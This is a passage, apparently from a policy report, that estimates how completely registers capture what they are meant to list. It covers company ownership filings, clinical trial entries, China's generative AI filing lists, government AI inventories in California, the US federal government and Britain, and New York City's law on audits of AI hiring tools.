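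The pace of filing suggests that doubt had an effect. Filings averaged about 900,000 a week for the rest of December and 400,000 a week in the first half of January. They usually surge before a deadline, as trial registrations did in 2005, but in December they fell slightly. The drop in January is harder to interpret because the original deadline had passed. By mid-January, about 14 million reports had been filed, which was 43% of the expected number, or somewhat less if some were corrections.

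In February FinCEN set a new deadline of March 21 for about 32 million entities, according to *FinCEN Sets March Deadline For Corporate Transparency Act* (Pinner, 2025). Before that date, the Treasury said it would not enforce the law against domestic companies, and an interim rule dated March 26 then exempted them (FinCEN, 2025). Owners who had complied gained nothing from the effort, which those who waited had avoided. Businesses may remember this the next time a duty looks as if it may not last, as some state AI laws do under federal challenge.

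The exemption means that most companies are now absent from the register because they do not have to file, rather than because they failed to. FinCEN now expects about 12,000 additional reports a year from foreign companies, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Summary of BOI Comments and Complaints* (2026). If every foreign company files, officials will be able to report full compliance, even though the exemption leaves out nearly all the companies the register was meant to list. FinCEN also told the inspector general that it was too early to say how many domestic companies would file in future.

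Most of the companies were small, so their filing rate is a poor guide to how a large AI developer would behave. But the reason for waiting applies to companies of any size, and a large company's lawyers are more likely to notice it.

### Entries that are there but wrong

*Accuracy* is the share of a register's entries that are correct, and it can be low even when coverage is high. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries on ClinicalTrials.gov used a phrase like "investigational drug" instead of naming the treatment. The trials still counted as registered, and the law set no standard for how informative an entry had to be. The journals required the name of the treatment, and by October only one of Merck's 184 entries was still vague.

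Zarin and colleagues found more gaps in the optional field for a trial's main outcome measure. Companies left it blank in 24% of the entries they added that summer, and Novartis filled it in for only 8 of its 239. Of 657 completed entries from the ten largest drug companies, 31% named both a specific measure and the time at which researchers would take it. A sponsor that has not committed to a measure can later choose whichever makes the drug look best.

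The accuracy of reported results remains a problem. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared results published in leading journals with those on the register for the same late-stage trials. It found at least one discrepancy in 74% of trials, though a single discrepancy may be trivial.

Britain's register of *people with significant control* has a more serious version of this problem. These are, broadly, people who hold more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. Since 2016, anyone setting up a company has had to name them or state that there are none, so nearly every company has an entry. But Companies House, which keeps the register, long accepted these statements without checking anyone's identity, so an owner could give an invented name or a stranger's.

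Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before they can set up a company or join an existing one (Companies House, 2025). Current directors and controllers had until November 17, 2026, according to the accountancy firm PKF Francis Clark (2026). BDO's *Mandatory identity verification at Companies House now in effect* estimates that 6 to 7 million people had to verify by then. Companies House reported that more than a million had done so before the duty began. An undated count from LegalVision, a law firm, puts the number above 2.5 million.

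The checks make Companies House a gatekeeper, because people cannot become directors without a code that proves their identity. Existing companies also need the codes for their regular confirmation statements. The transition ended too recently for anyone to know how many false entries the checks will remove. The quarterly statistics from Companies House (2026) will not show this directly, because they count appointments that meet the identity requirement, not entries that are true.

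An identity check shows that the named person is real, but not that this person controls the company. A criminal can pay someone with a genuine passport to pose as the owner. Suppose that money launderers control 20 of the 1,000 companies on a register and name stand-ins for all 20, while the other 980 companies name their true owners. The register has 100% coverage and 98% accuracy, but it names none of the launderers.

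False entries in a register of company owners do much more harm than random errors would, because the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to lie. Investigators can catch them only with outside evidence, such as bank records. An AI developer could similarly register a model on time but understate its training compute, and a regulator might not notice without records from the company that supplied the computing power.

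## China's filing system for generative AI services

Chinese app stores now check whether AI apps have gone through a state filing system. The system covers *generative AI*, software that produces text, images, audio or video. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed a national filing and 955 applications had registered with local offices, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

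### Who files what

The rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. They don't cover research or tools that a company uses only internally. Public services must file if they can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Almost any popular chatbot fits that description, but the developer of a small homework helper could honestly doubt that theirs does, so the wording leaves room for a recognition gap.

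Many providers must also file their algorithms separately. In the guide *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) trace this duty to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and 2023 rules on synthetic text, voices and images. The 2023 rules bind the companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, give the example of a product that combines a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. Its developer files the model under the generative AI rules and the other two as algorithms. One product can therefore appear on both lists, so adding the lists together would count it twice.

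A company with its own model submits its generative AI filing to the provincial office, and the national regulator completes the filing. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has filed can use a lighter procedure and register with the local office. For example, if a travel agency adds a chatbot that runs on another firm's filed model, the agency registers the chatbot, and the model's developer has already gone through the longer review.

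Yin and colleagues report that developers making the full filing describe how they manage risks, protect data, keep records, moderate content and keep humans in charge. Developers also assess their model's safety and submit the results. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* governs this assessment and defines "illegal and unhealthy information" mainly by 29 types of risk. Officials tend to be more cautious about products that depend on foreign software or servers. In Beijing, the average filing took two months by February 2026, after officials began guiding applicants one to one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

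The public sees little of this material. When the regulator first released the list in April 2024, each entry gave the model's name, the company, its region and a filing number, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024). Those details do not include the number of users or the training compute that American and European laws rely on.

Apps already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, prominently in the app or on the product page. Users and competitors can therefore spot an app without a number and report it. A researcher could draw a random sample of apps and measure how many show a valid number. But a sample from an app store that already checks filings would overstate coverage, because the apps most likely to lack a number would not be in the store.

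### How the lists have grown

The regulator now publishes new counts about every two months. The table combines its latest notice with earlier ones, as reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and the follow-up to the latter for March and April. The summer figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and a later Yicai report.

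| Period | New national filings | New local registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | | | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

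Every total equals the previous total plus the new entries, so the regulator has subtracted nothing since 2024. The 1,245 is therefore the number of filings ever completed. Some of the filed services must have closed since 2024, so the number still running is lower by an unknown amount.

Entries for services that are still running may also be out of date. The regulator reported only one changed filing for September and October, although AI companies often replace their models. Companies may file new versions as new entries, or they may not have to report them at all, in which case an entry may describe a model that the service no longer uses.

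Local registrations grew much faster than national filings after the spring. On April 30, the regulator launched a campaign against "disorder" in AI applications, and failure to file was one of its first targets, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). Existing apps may have been registered in a rush, as clinical trials were before the medical journals' deadline. But new apps may also have become more common, and local offices release registrations in batches. In November, Beijing announced 106 at once, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

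### App stores as gatekeepers

Apple removed more than a hundred AI apps from its Chinese store in 2023, the year the rules took effect. Yin and colleagues report that Chinese authorities now expect app stores to verify compliance before listing a service. During the first phase of the 2026 campaign, Huawei's app store added a check of generative AI filings to its review, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) adds that the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have tightened their vetting of developers and recheck apps they already list. Rechecking matters because a developer can add a chatbot to an app after the store has approved it.

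A company that sells to phone users may lose most of its customers if the main stores refuse its app, so even a burdensome filing is worth making. The stores also have little to gain from risking trouble with the regulator to protect one small developer. Phone makers must file their own services too. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists seven services that run on the phone itself and completed filings in July.

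App stores can check only the services they list. Websites do not need a listing, and neither do *mini-programs*, which are small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat. Many AI *agents* do not need one either. In these Chinese reports, agents are often custom chatbots that users build and share on a company's platform. The platform can check them, but it may host thousands and earn money from the traffic they bring.

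### What the campaigns found

Officials dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including mini-programs, web applications and agents, over about two months in the spring of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*. The campaign's targets included face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled AI content, so the total is not a count of unregistered services.

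Shanghai's figures show that this reading could be misleading. TechNode reports that the city's regulator took down about 2,700 agents in a campaign against six kinds of violation, including unregistered services and tools that "undress" people in photographs. Only three services faced penalties for failing to meet registration requirements, though officials may have removed other unregistered agents without a formal penalty. Shanghai's agents would also make up three-quarters of the national total, which is odd for one city. Perhaps Shanghai counted every agent while the national regulator counted some of the platforms that hosted them.

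In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, officials dealt with a larger number, more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents. Again, they were looking for other problems besides missing filings, including weak safety filters, tampered training data and missing labels. In the second phase they dealt with about 2,400 more websites and apps, mainly for harmful content such as false information and impersonation.

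The figure of 14,000 products is little help in estimating the lists' coverage. At the end of June the two lists had 1,586 entries between them. If 1% of the 14,000 products were services that should have had their own entry but did not, the lists would be missing 140 services and would cover 92% of the known total. If the share were 10%, they would be missing 1,400 and would cover 53%. Nothing published about the campaign helps to choose between these shares, and both rough calculations leave out the services that officials never found.

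Shanghai's three penalties are no better as a measure of coverage. The city had 82 models and 87 applications on its lists, so three penalties would imply coverage of 98%, but only if its regulator had found and punished every unregistered service.

### Which services are probably on the lists

There is no public figure for how many services ought to file, and counts of companies can't replace one, because a company may run several public services or none. The available counts also differ widely. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports that Chinese entrepreneurs set up 55,000 generative AI companies in those six months alone. The industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026), from the 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, cites a state research institute's June count of only about 6,600 AI companies of every kind. The two counts must define an AI company very differently.

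The filing system probably covers nearly all large consumer apps. They need the app stores, their owners employ lawyers, and the regulator is unlikely to miss them. Yin and colleagues also report that an unfiled service is more likely to be taken down if it has many users. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were on the list by March 2025, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025).

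A few such apps account for much of the country's use of AI. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). China had 602 million generative AI users at the end of 2025, according to TMTPost's *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln* (2026). The lists therefore probably cover more than 90% of public services when weighted by users. Nobody has measured this share, so the estimate is a judgement based on the size of the leading apps and the pressure on them to file.

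Coverage of small apps, agents and mini-programs must be much lower, and the growth of local registrations suggests how low it was. The list had 530 registered applications at the end of April 2026 and 955 six months later. If all 955 were already operating in April, the list then covered at most 55% of them. Many were surely new, so the true figure for these apps was higher. But the 955 exclude every app that has still not registered, and counting those would lower the estimate.

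It is also unclear how many small agents need an entry. An agent that a user builds on a filed platform might count as part of that platform's service, while the same agent on its own website might need to register. Measured coverage would be very low if a researcher counted every agent as a separate service, but might be nearly complete if they counted only the platforms.

Internal business use falls outside the filing system's scope. A bank whose staff use a model to summarise contracts has nothing to file, however many customers the summaries affect. The gap is large. Beijing's main AI companies have served more than 30,000 institutions, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Some of these institutions will have built public services, but many presumably use AI only in their own work.

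The filing system covers public services, so it cannot show how many copies of a downloadable model exist or who has modified them. DeepSeek has filed its service, for example, but anyone can also download its models and run them on their own computers. A company that does this has a duty to the regulator if it offers its copy to the Chinese public, but not if only its staff use it. A developer that only publishes a model for download, without running a service, may not appear in the filings at all.

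### A register that works partly as a licence

In practice, a company must satisfy officials before it can enter the main app stores, although the Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, sounds milder because it means putting something on record. Lawyers writing on Mondaq call the safety assessment a pivotal step in bringing a product to market.

A licence, unlike an ordinary register, raises coverage by keeping some services from launching. Suppose that 1,000 services would launch if nobody had to file, and that 600 of them file successfully. If the other 400 launch anyway, coverage is 60%. If 300 of those 400 never launch, only 700 services exist and coverage is 86%. The list has the same 600 entries in both cases, and coverage is higher in the second only because the public lost 300 services, some of them dangerous and others whose developers simply couldn't afford the paperwork.

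Nobody knows how many services China has deterred, because the regulator's notices count only completed filings, not applications that officials rejected or companies abandoned. There are some signs of deterrence. The extra caution towards products built on foreign systems gives their developers a reason to stay away. Rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human friend or partner, came into force in July 2026, and only one of the 133 services that completed filings in September and October was a companion. This may just be because the rules were new. The criminal case against the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, is more likely to frighten other developers, although it concerns pornographic content rather than a missing filing.

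However, companies completed more than twice as many national filings in September and October as in January and February, and small developers can avoid the full review by using a model that someone else has filed. Filings probably would not grow this fast if the system kept most newcomers out. The licence view therefore fits companies that train their own models better than those that build apps on top of them. A government that copied China's forms but let unfiled services stay in the app stores should expect much lower coverage of both kinds of company.

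## Inventories of AI used by governments

Some governments also keep lists of the AI they use themselves. These lists should be easy to complete, since a government knows where to find its own departments and can order them to answer. California, the US federal government and Britain all publish one, and each list has at some point grown much faster than that government's use of AI. Comparing the earlier and later counts gives a rough idea of how much the earlier one missed.

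### California's missing systems

California's first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems was empty. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records survey replies from 198 of 204 agencies, after weekly email reminders. The survey form gave the legal definition of a high-risk system, which covers systems that assist or replace human decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect". The same law defines an automated decision system as one that produces a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation.

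COMPAS produces scores that help decide which rehabilitation programmes a prisoner enters. The corrections department has used it for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*. The employment department used a Thomson Reuters tool to score unemployment claims for fraud. CalMatters reports that the department paused benefits for 1.1 million people at the end of 2020 after using the tool, and that about 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate. The department also declared no high-risk systems, and it refused to say whether it still used the tool. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing the risks of similar systems would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with an inventory that lists no such systems.

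For the second inventory, the California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than for the first, mainly because it now counted the State University's 24 campuses and offices as one body. It received 175 answers and excused the other seven agencies, mostly because a parent department had answered for them or the law did not cover them. The corrections department declared three systems in use, the State University declared two, and the employment department declared one. One of the university's systems monitors students during online exams, and the other flags essays that AI may have written.

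KPBS reports that the department credits the higher count to a more thorough review. Department staff met agencies and asked whether the automated features were switched on, whether the output materially affected anyone and in what area of life, and whether officials acted on it directly or weighed it with other evidence. But the department says it interviewed only agencies that had already declared a system, so the 165 that declared none apparently faced no such questions. The interviews could remove mistaken entries, but they couldn't uncover a system at an agency that had answered "none". The rise from zero to six therefore probably came mostly from agencies reading the definition differently, perhaps because journalists had already named COMPAS and the fraud tool.

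Six agencies withdrew seven systems after looking at the definition again. Most of these withdrawals are easy to accept. The transportation department's two tools support traffic research, not decisions about individuals, and a science museum had listed a camera system with its automated features turned off. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal of "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is less clear. The department said the tool only compiles data, which the law exempts. The technology department agreed with all seven withdrawals and published the agencies' reasons, so outsiders can at least judge them.

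The law leaves out the courts, local governments, the University of California, the legislature and most state boards. A local police force can therefore use facial recognition, and a school can grade essays with AI, without either use appearing in the inventory.

Even for the agencies the law covers, it is unclear which systems they must report. The law introduces its six areas of life with the word "including", so they could be examples rather than a complete list. The department accepted entries for unemployment insurance and cannabis licensing, which are not among the six, yet it treats tax systems as outside them. A tax office could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. KPBS notes that the inventory also omits the State University's contract for ChatGPT and the state's own AI assistant, Poppy. Whether either belongs in the inventory depends on how staff use it, because a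 tool that only drafts letters may not affect any decision.

### The US federal inventory

The federal inventory is much broader than California's. The White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to report nearly every use of AI, including harmless uses and those still in development. Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133 for 2024, which makes the rise 69%. Government Executive puts the rise at 105% because it starts from 1,757, apparently an earlier count for 2024.

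Many of these uses are not in operation. About 9% had ended, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of those with a known status were pilots or had not started.

NASA's list grew from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). She attributed the jump to changed reporting requirements, feedback on the previous year's list, and the inclusion of research and development. If she is right, the 2024 list contained only about 4% of the uses that the 2025 approach would have counted that year.

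OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts basic and applied research, unless the aim is to build an AI application for the agency or the AI already influences decisions about people. A research project can therefore be exempt one year and listed the next without any change to its software. The Department of Energy's count also rose in 2023, when the department clarified what counted as research, then fell, then rose again to 340 in 2025. NASA's explanation suggests that some of its missing entries belong to the scope gap, because the old rules exempted them, and others to the recognition gap, because NASA had misread those rules.

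The jump also allows a rough estimate of how complete the whole 2024 inventory was. If NASA's 407 extra entries were the only new ones that described older uses, the 2024 inventory covered 2,133 of 2,540 uses, or 84%. If all the new entries described older uses, it covered 2,133 of 3,611, or 59%. Uses that ended should not distort these estimates much, because agencies must keep them on the list for one more year. But both figures are too high if some uses were on neither list.

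By design, the inventory excludes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, and AI at other agencies that is part of a national security system. Nobody outside government can say how large this gap is. Brookings adds that the inventory does not account for AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Agencies may also report 20 everyday uses, such as drafting documents or writing code, once for the whole organisation. Over three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, so one inventory entry can cover a great deal of use.

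### Uses that agencies declare low-risk

A federal agency that classifies a use of AI as "high-impact" must test it, assess its effects and monitor it. Agencies had to meet these requirements by April 2026 or stop using the AI. This gives officials a reason to decide that a use is not high-impact. In the 2025 inventory, agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact and decided that another 110 were not, although the rules presume that they are.

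The test changed between the two inventories. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's cover AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Under the newer test, an official who uses a risk score alongside other evidence can argue that the score was not the main basis for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all.

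Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had labelled risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies gave the "principal basis" test as their reason in more than half of the 32 cases. Another eight uses gained the label.

These figures give two estimates of the share of risky uses that agencies recognise. If all 110 disputed uses should have carried the label, agencies recognised 445 of 555, or 80%. If all 32 downgrades were mistakes, they recognised 175 of 207, or 85%. Some of the decisions were surely correct, which would make the true rates higher. But neither estimate includes risky uses that agencies never listed or never considered risky, which would lower the rates.

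FedScoop also reports that some agencies removed the high-impact label from uses around the time of the April deadline. Some may have looked more closely and found that the label did not apply. But heavier duties would also lead agencies to read the definition more narrowly, as the model in the first section predicts. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation were missing some of the required information about how the agency controlled the risks.

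Missing details are an old problem. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 20 agencies' inventories for 2022 and found 15 incomplete or inaccurate. This finding mainly concerns the entries themselves, many of which lacked required details such as the stage of development, so it does not mean that three-quarters of agencies had left out AI systems. Two inventories also listed things that the agencies later decided were not AI.

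### What auditors found at the tax agency

Looking for missing systems requires auditing a single agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In June 2025 the IRS's internal list had 126 active uses. The agency could keep 65 off the public list because they were too sensitive or were exempt research, so it could publish the other 61 (48%). In December 2024 it had published 49 of 107 uses.

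The internal list also had gaps. The first inventory the IRS published, in August 2022, had 10 entries. The auditors found 43 other uses that the agency had started before that date but did not add to its internal list until 2023 or later. The first inventory therefore covered at most 10 of 53 uses, or 19%. If the agency could have left about half of the 43 off a public list, as with its later uses, coverage was closer to a third. Some of the gap comes from changing rules. For example, agencies had to report every regression model, a common statistical tool, in 2023 but not in 2024.

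Delays continued after 2022. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to identify employees who might misuse its systems, but the tool was not added to the internal list until June 2025.

The auditors also found AI tools still missing from the inventory. One contractor, ID.me, checked taxpayers' identities using biometric technology, and the officials in charge of the contract did not know that it used AI. The agency's criminal investigators had bought AI tools that gather information online to help build cases. They said the 2024 rules were unclear about commercial products, and that listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. The first reason is an example of the recognition gap and the second of the filing gap. The investigators planned to add seven entries.

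If only those seven uses were missing, the internal list had 126 of 133, or 95%. The true figure is probably lower, because the agency had not checked thousands of contract documents for AI. It already owned software that could search the full text of its contracts, and the software's own AI features were on the inventory. But in May 2025 procurement officials had no plans to use it to look for AI.

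The totals also depend on what counts as one use. The IRS built a tool to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units now use it to choose returns for ordinary audits. The agency lists this as one use, but the auditors thought separate entries would be more accurate. A count can therefore rise because an agency splits its entries, even if it finds no new uses.

### Britain's records before and after the mandate

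Britain launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template explaining what a tool does, why they use it and how it affects decisions, and the government publishes the completed record. Participation was voluntary at first, and hardly any public bodies took part.

| Date | Published records | Rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 6 | Voluntary |
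| February 2024 | 7 | Government announces a mandate for its departments |
| May 2025 | 59 | Mandatory, and part of the spending rules since February |
| April 2026 | 125 | The same |

The first three counts come from *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) by the campaign group Public Law Project, *How is AI being used in UK government* by the law firm Burges Salmon, and *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) by the Government Digital Service. The last comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, published on a website of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

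The mandate did not work at once. According to Jones, a deadline of July 31, 2024 passed without any new records. In Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, Elena Hess-Rheingans, an official who worked on the standard, explains that a decision at the top does not mean that teams will start filing. Her colleagues had to help departments find their tools and complete the records.

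The government then made publication a condition of complying with its rules on digital spending. In principle, the officials who approve spending can enforce this condition. Departments had published almost 30 records in the two months before the change, as PublicTechnology reported that February. Between May 2025 and April 2026 they added about six a month, so the new condition did not visibly speed up publication. The earlier, faster publication followed months of work with departments and the release of a detailed policy on which tools they had to record. Late in 2024 the Guardian had also reported that many departments were not listing their AI. Practical help and bad publicity therefore seem to have mattered more than the spending rule, though departments may have published their easiest records first.

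A spending check can also miss tools that staff build without a purchase that needs approval, and AI that a supplier adds to software the department already has. OMB has told American agencies to require suppliers, when appropriate, to disclose their use of AI. This is a form of third-party notification, and it could have alerted the IRS to ID.me's technology.

### Did Britain publish every tool?

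The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all "currently identified" tools covered by the mandate. It says this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

The first claim may be true, but the second does not follow from it. Each department identifies its own tools, so a department that found only two of its 20 tools and published both would have met the commitment. The commitment also covered only tools identified by March 2025 and excluded "arm's-length bodies" (public bodies, such as the prison service, that work at some distance from ministers). In terms of the coverage chain, the government achieved a filing rate of 100% but gave no information about recognition. In an earlier answer, published on Parallel Parliament, a minister had admitted that the government had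 "no comprehensive view" of the automated tools it used.

An outside list is a better test. The Public Law Project's register listed 41 tools in February 2023 and 55 by that October. The government had seven records when the mandate was announced, so they could cover at most 13% of those 55 tools. Public Law Project's *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent* notes that the Home Office and the welfare department, both large users of such tools, had submitted no records.

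The same comparison today would be a dual-record estimate, but nobody appears to have published how many tools are on both lists. If 20 of the 55 outside tools had an official record, the government's coverage would be 36%, and its 125 records would imply about 344 tools in all. If 40 had one, coverage would be 73% and the total about 172. Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall wrote in *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* (October 2025) that many high-risk systems known to British campaigners were still missing from the official register. The overlap was therefore far from complete at the time, but departments have published more records since.

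Anyone doing the matching would first have to remove retired tools and those that belong to police forces or councils, which the mandate does not cover. The outside list is also getting old, and it still had 55 tools in 2025, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*, so it can't be used to check whether departments record newer ones. The two lists may not be independent either. Campaigners look for controversial tools, which departments may be slowest to describe, and that would make official coverage look too low. If campaigners learned of some tools from official records, that would make coverage look too high.

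Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that deal directly with the public or have a "significant influence" on decisions that affect people, including tools that only sort or score cases for a human to decide. An American agency could argue that such a tool was not the "principal basis" for a decision and so not high-impact. But the British policy excludes local government, purely internal tools and models that only inform broad policy. Departments can also withhold details they would not have to release under freedom of information law. They are supposed to leave out the whole record only in rare cases, such as when a tool's existence is secret.

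### Input values for public bodies

The table assigns the main shortfalls to the three gaps.

| Shortfall | Gap | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| California: courts, local government and schools | Scope | Unknown |
| California: nothing declared in the first inventory | Recognition | COMPAS and probably several others |
| US: defence and intelligence | Scope | Unknown |
| US: NASA's additional entries | Scope and recognition | 407 uses |
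| US: uses presumed high-impact but declared not to be | Recognition, where the agency was wrong | Up to 110 uses |
| IRS: uses kept off the public list | Scope | 65 of 126 |
| IRS: criminal investigators' tools | Recognition and filing | At least 7 |
| Britain: local government | Scope | Unknown |
| Britain: no new records by the July 2024 deadline | Filing, for tools that departments already knew of | Unknown |

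Australia is an example of a low filing rate. Its government told most federal agencies to publish a statement on their use of AI by February 2025, but set no penalty and kept no central list of which agencies had complied. Bello y Villarino and colleagues looked for statements from 224 agencies and found 101, or 45%. Some of the 224 did not have to publish one, so the rate among those that had to was probably higher.

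The following values apply to a public list of AI used by bodies that an inventory law covers. They are judgements based on the cases above.

| Share | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within scope | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Recognised | 20% | 60% | 85% |
| Filed | 45% | 90% | 97% |

The low value for scope comes from the IRS, which could publish 48% of its uses. A tax agency has more reason than most to hide how it chooses whom to check, so other bodies should be able to publish a larger share. The high value is for a body with little secret work or research, and no measurement supports it directly. Estimates of coverage for the whole public sector should use lower values, because these laws often leave out police forces, councils and schools.

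The low value for recognition comes from the IRS's first inventory. California's first inventory would give zero, but that result lasted only one year. The central value is near the bottom of the 59% to 84% range for the 2024 federal inventory, because the IRS audit shows that some tools are missing from every list. The high value is near the top of that range and matches the share of risky uses that kept their label.

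The filing values range from 45%, Australia's rate, to 97%, the share of Californian bodies that answered the first survey. Both are shares of agencies that responded, not of the uses they filed, so they may be too high. The central value is below California's rate because British departments took until the end of 2025 to publish tools they had identified by March.

Multiplying the central values gives coverage of about 38%, though an estimate for all deployments must also include private employers. Perfect filing would raise coverage only to 42%, while perfect recognition would raise it to 63%. Reminders and deadlines mainly improve filing, so they would increase coverage less than searching contracts for AI and questioning the agencies that report none.

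## AI used by companies: New York City's hiring law, the EU database and likely coverage

A government can order its own departments to list their AI, but it knows far less about what companies use, and companies often have more reason not to disclose it. The best evidence on how companies respond to disclosure rules comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the audit on their website, and tell candidates about the tool.

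The city keeps no central list of these audits. But if every employer complied, the postings together would show every such tool in use. They are in effect a scattered register, with the same three possible gaps.

The definition leaves employers a lot of discretion. A tool counts only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Examining the software therefore can't show whether the law applies, since two employers can use the same tool and only one of them be covered because the other gives the score less weight.

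### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search for these postings by 155 student investigators at Cornell University. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

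| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Even the 5% that posted an audit is probably too high for employers in general, because the researchers included in their list 14 employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. A random draw would have picked about 11 of them, so the search may have found only about seven new audits.

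The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and cannot tell whether the employer had anything to post. They reject the conclusion that 95% of employers broke the law. Their seven possible explanations for null compliance fit the three gaps as follows.

| Why the students might have found nothing | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | None |
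| It does not know about the law | Recognition gap |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Recognition gap, or scope gap if it is right |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Filing gap |
| It has an audit but decided not to post it | Filing gap |
| It sends notices to candidates by email or post | None, but outsiders cannot see the notice |
| It posted the documents where the students did not find them | None, but the search undercounts |

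The replies to Consumer Reports suggest the third explanation is common. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of these may have used no hiring tools. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so a disclosure law can change what companies do without adding an entry to any list.

Coverage depends on how many employers use a covered tool, and no reliable figure exists. If 10% of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used one, the 14 audits would cover 52% of them. If half did, the audits would cover 10%. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which may help narrow the range.

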